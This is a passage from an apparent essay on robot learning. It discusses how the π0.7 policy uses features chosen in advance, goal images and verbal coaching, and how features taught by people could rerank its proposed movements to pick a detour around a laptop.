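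Speed and quality are features in the sense used here, since each is a number for one aspect of the task. The developers named them before training, and the paper reports that diverse data improved performance when the model also received this kind of detailed context. So one of the leading large policies already depends partly on features that people chose in advance. But these features describe what nearly everyone wants, and an owner can't use them to request a greater distance from the laptop, because the training data had no label for that distance.

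π0.7 also accepts pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, which a second model generates. These can specify a grip or a fold that is hard to describe. People can coach the robot in words as well. In one example, a person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers can then use such coaching to train the part of the model that chooses the next step, so that the robot can do the task alone.

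Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and use taught features to choose among its proposals, much as Bahety and colleagues did with costs based on people's corrections.

This works only if the policy sometimes proposes a suitable movement. If each proposal has a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the laptop, a batch of 20 contains at least one detour 88 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, the figure falls to 18 per cent. The robot would have learned which route its owner wanted but would rarely have it among its options, so someone would have to demonstrate the detour.
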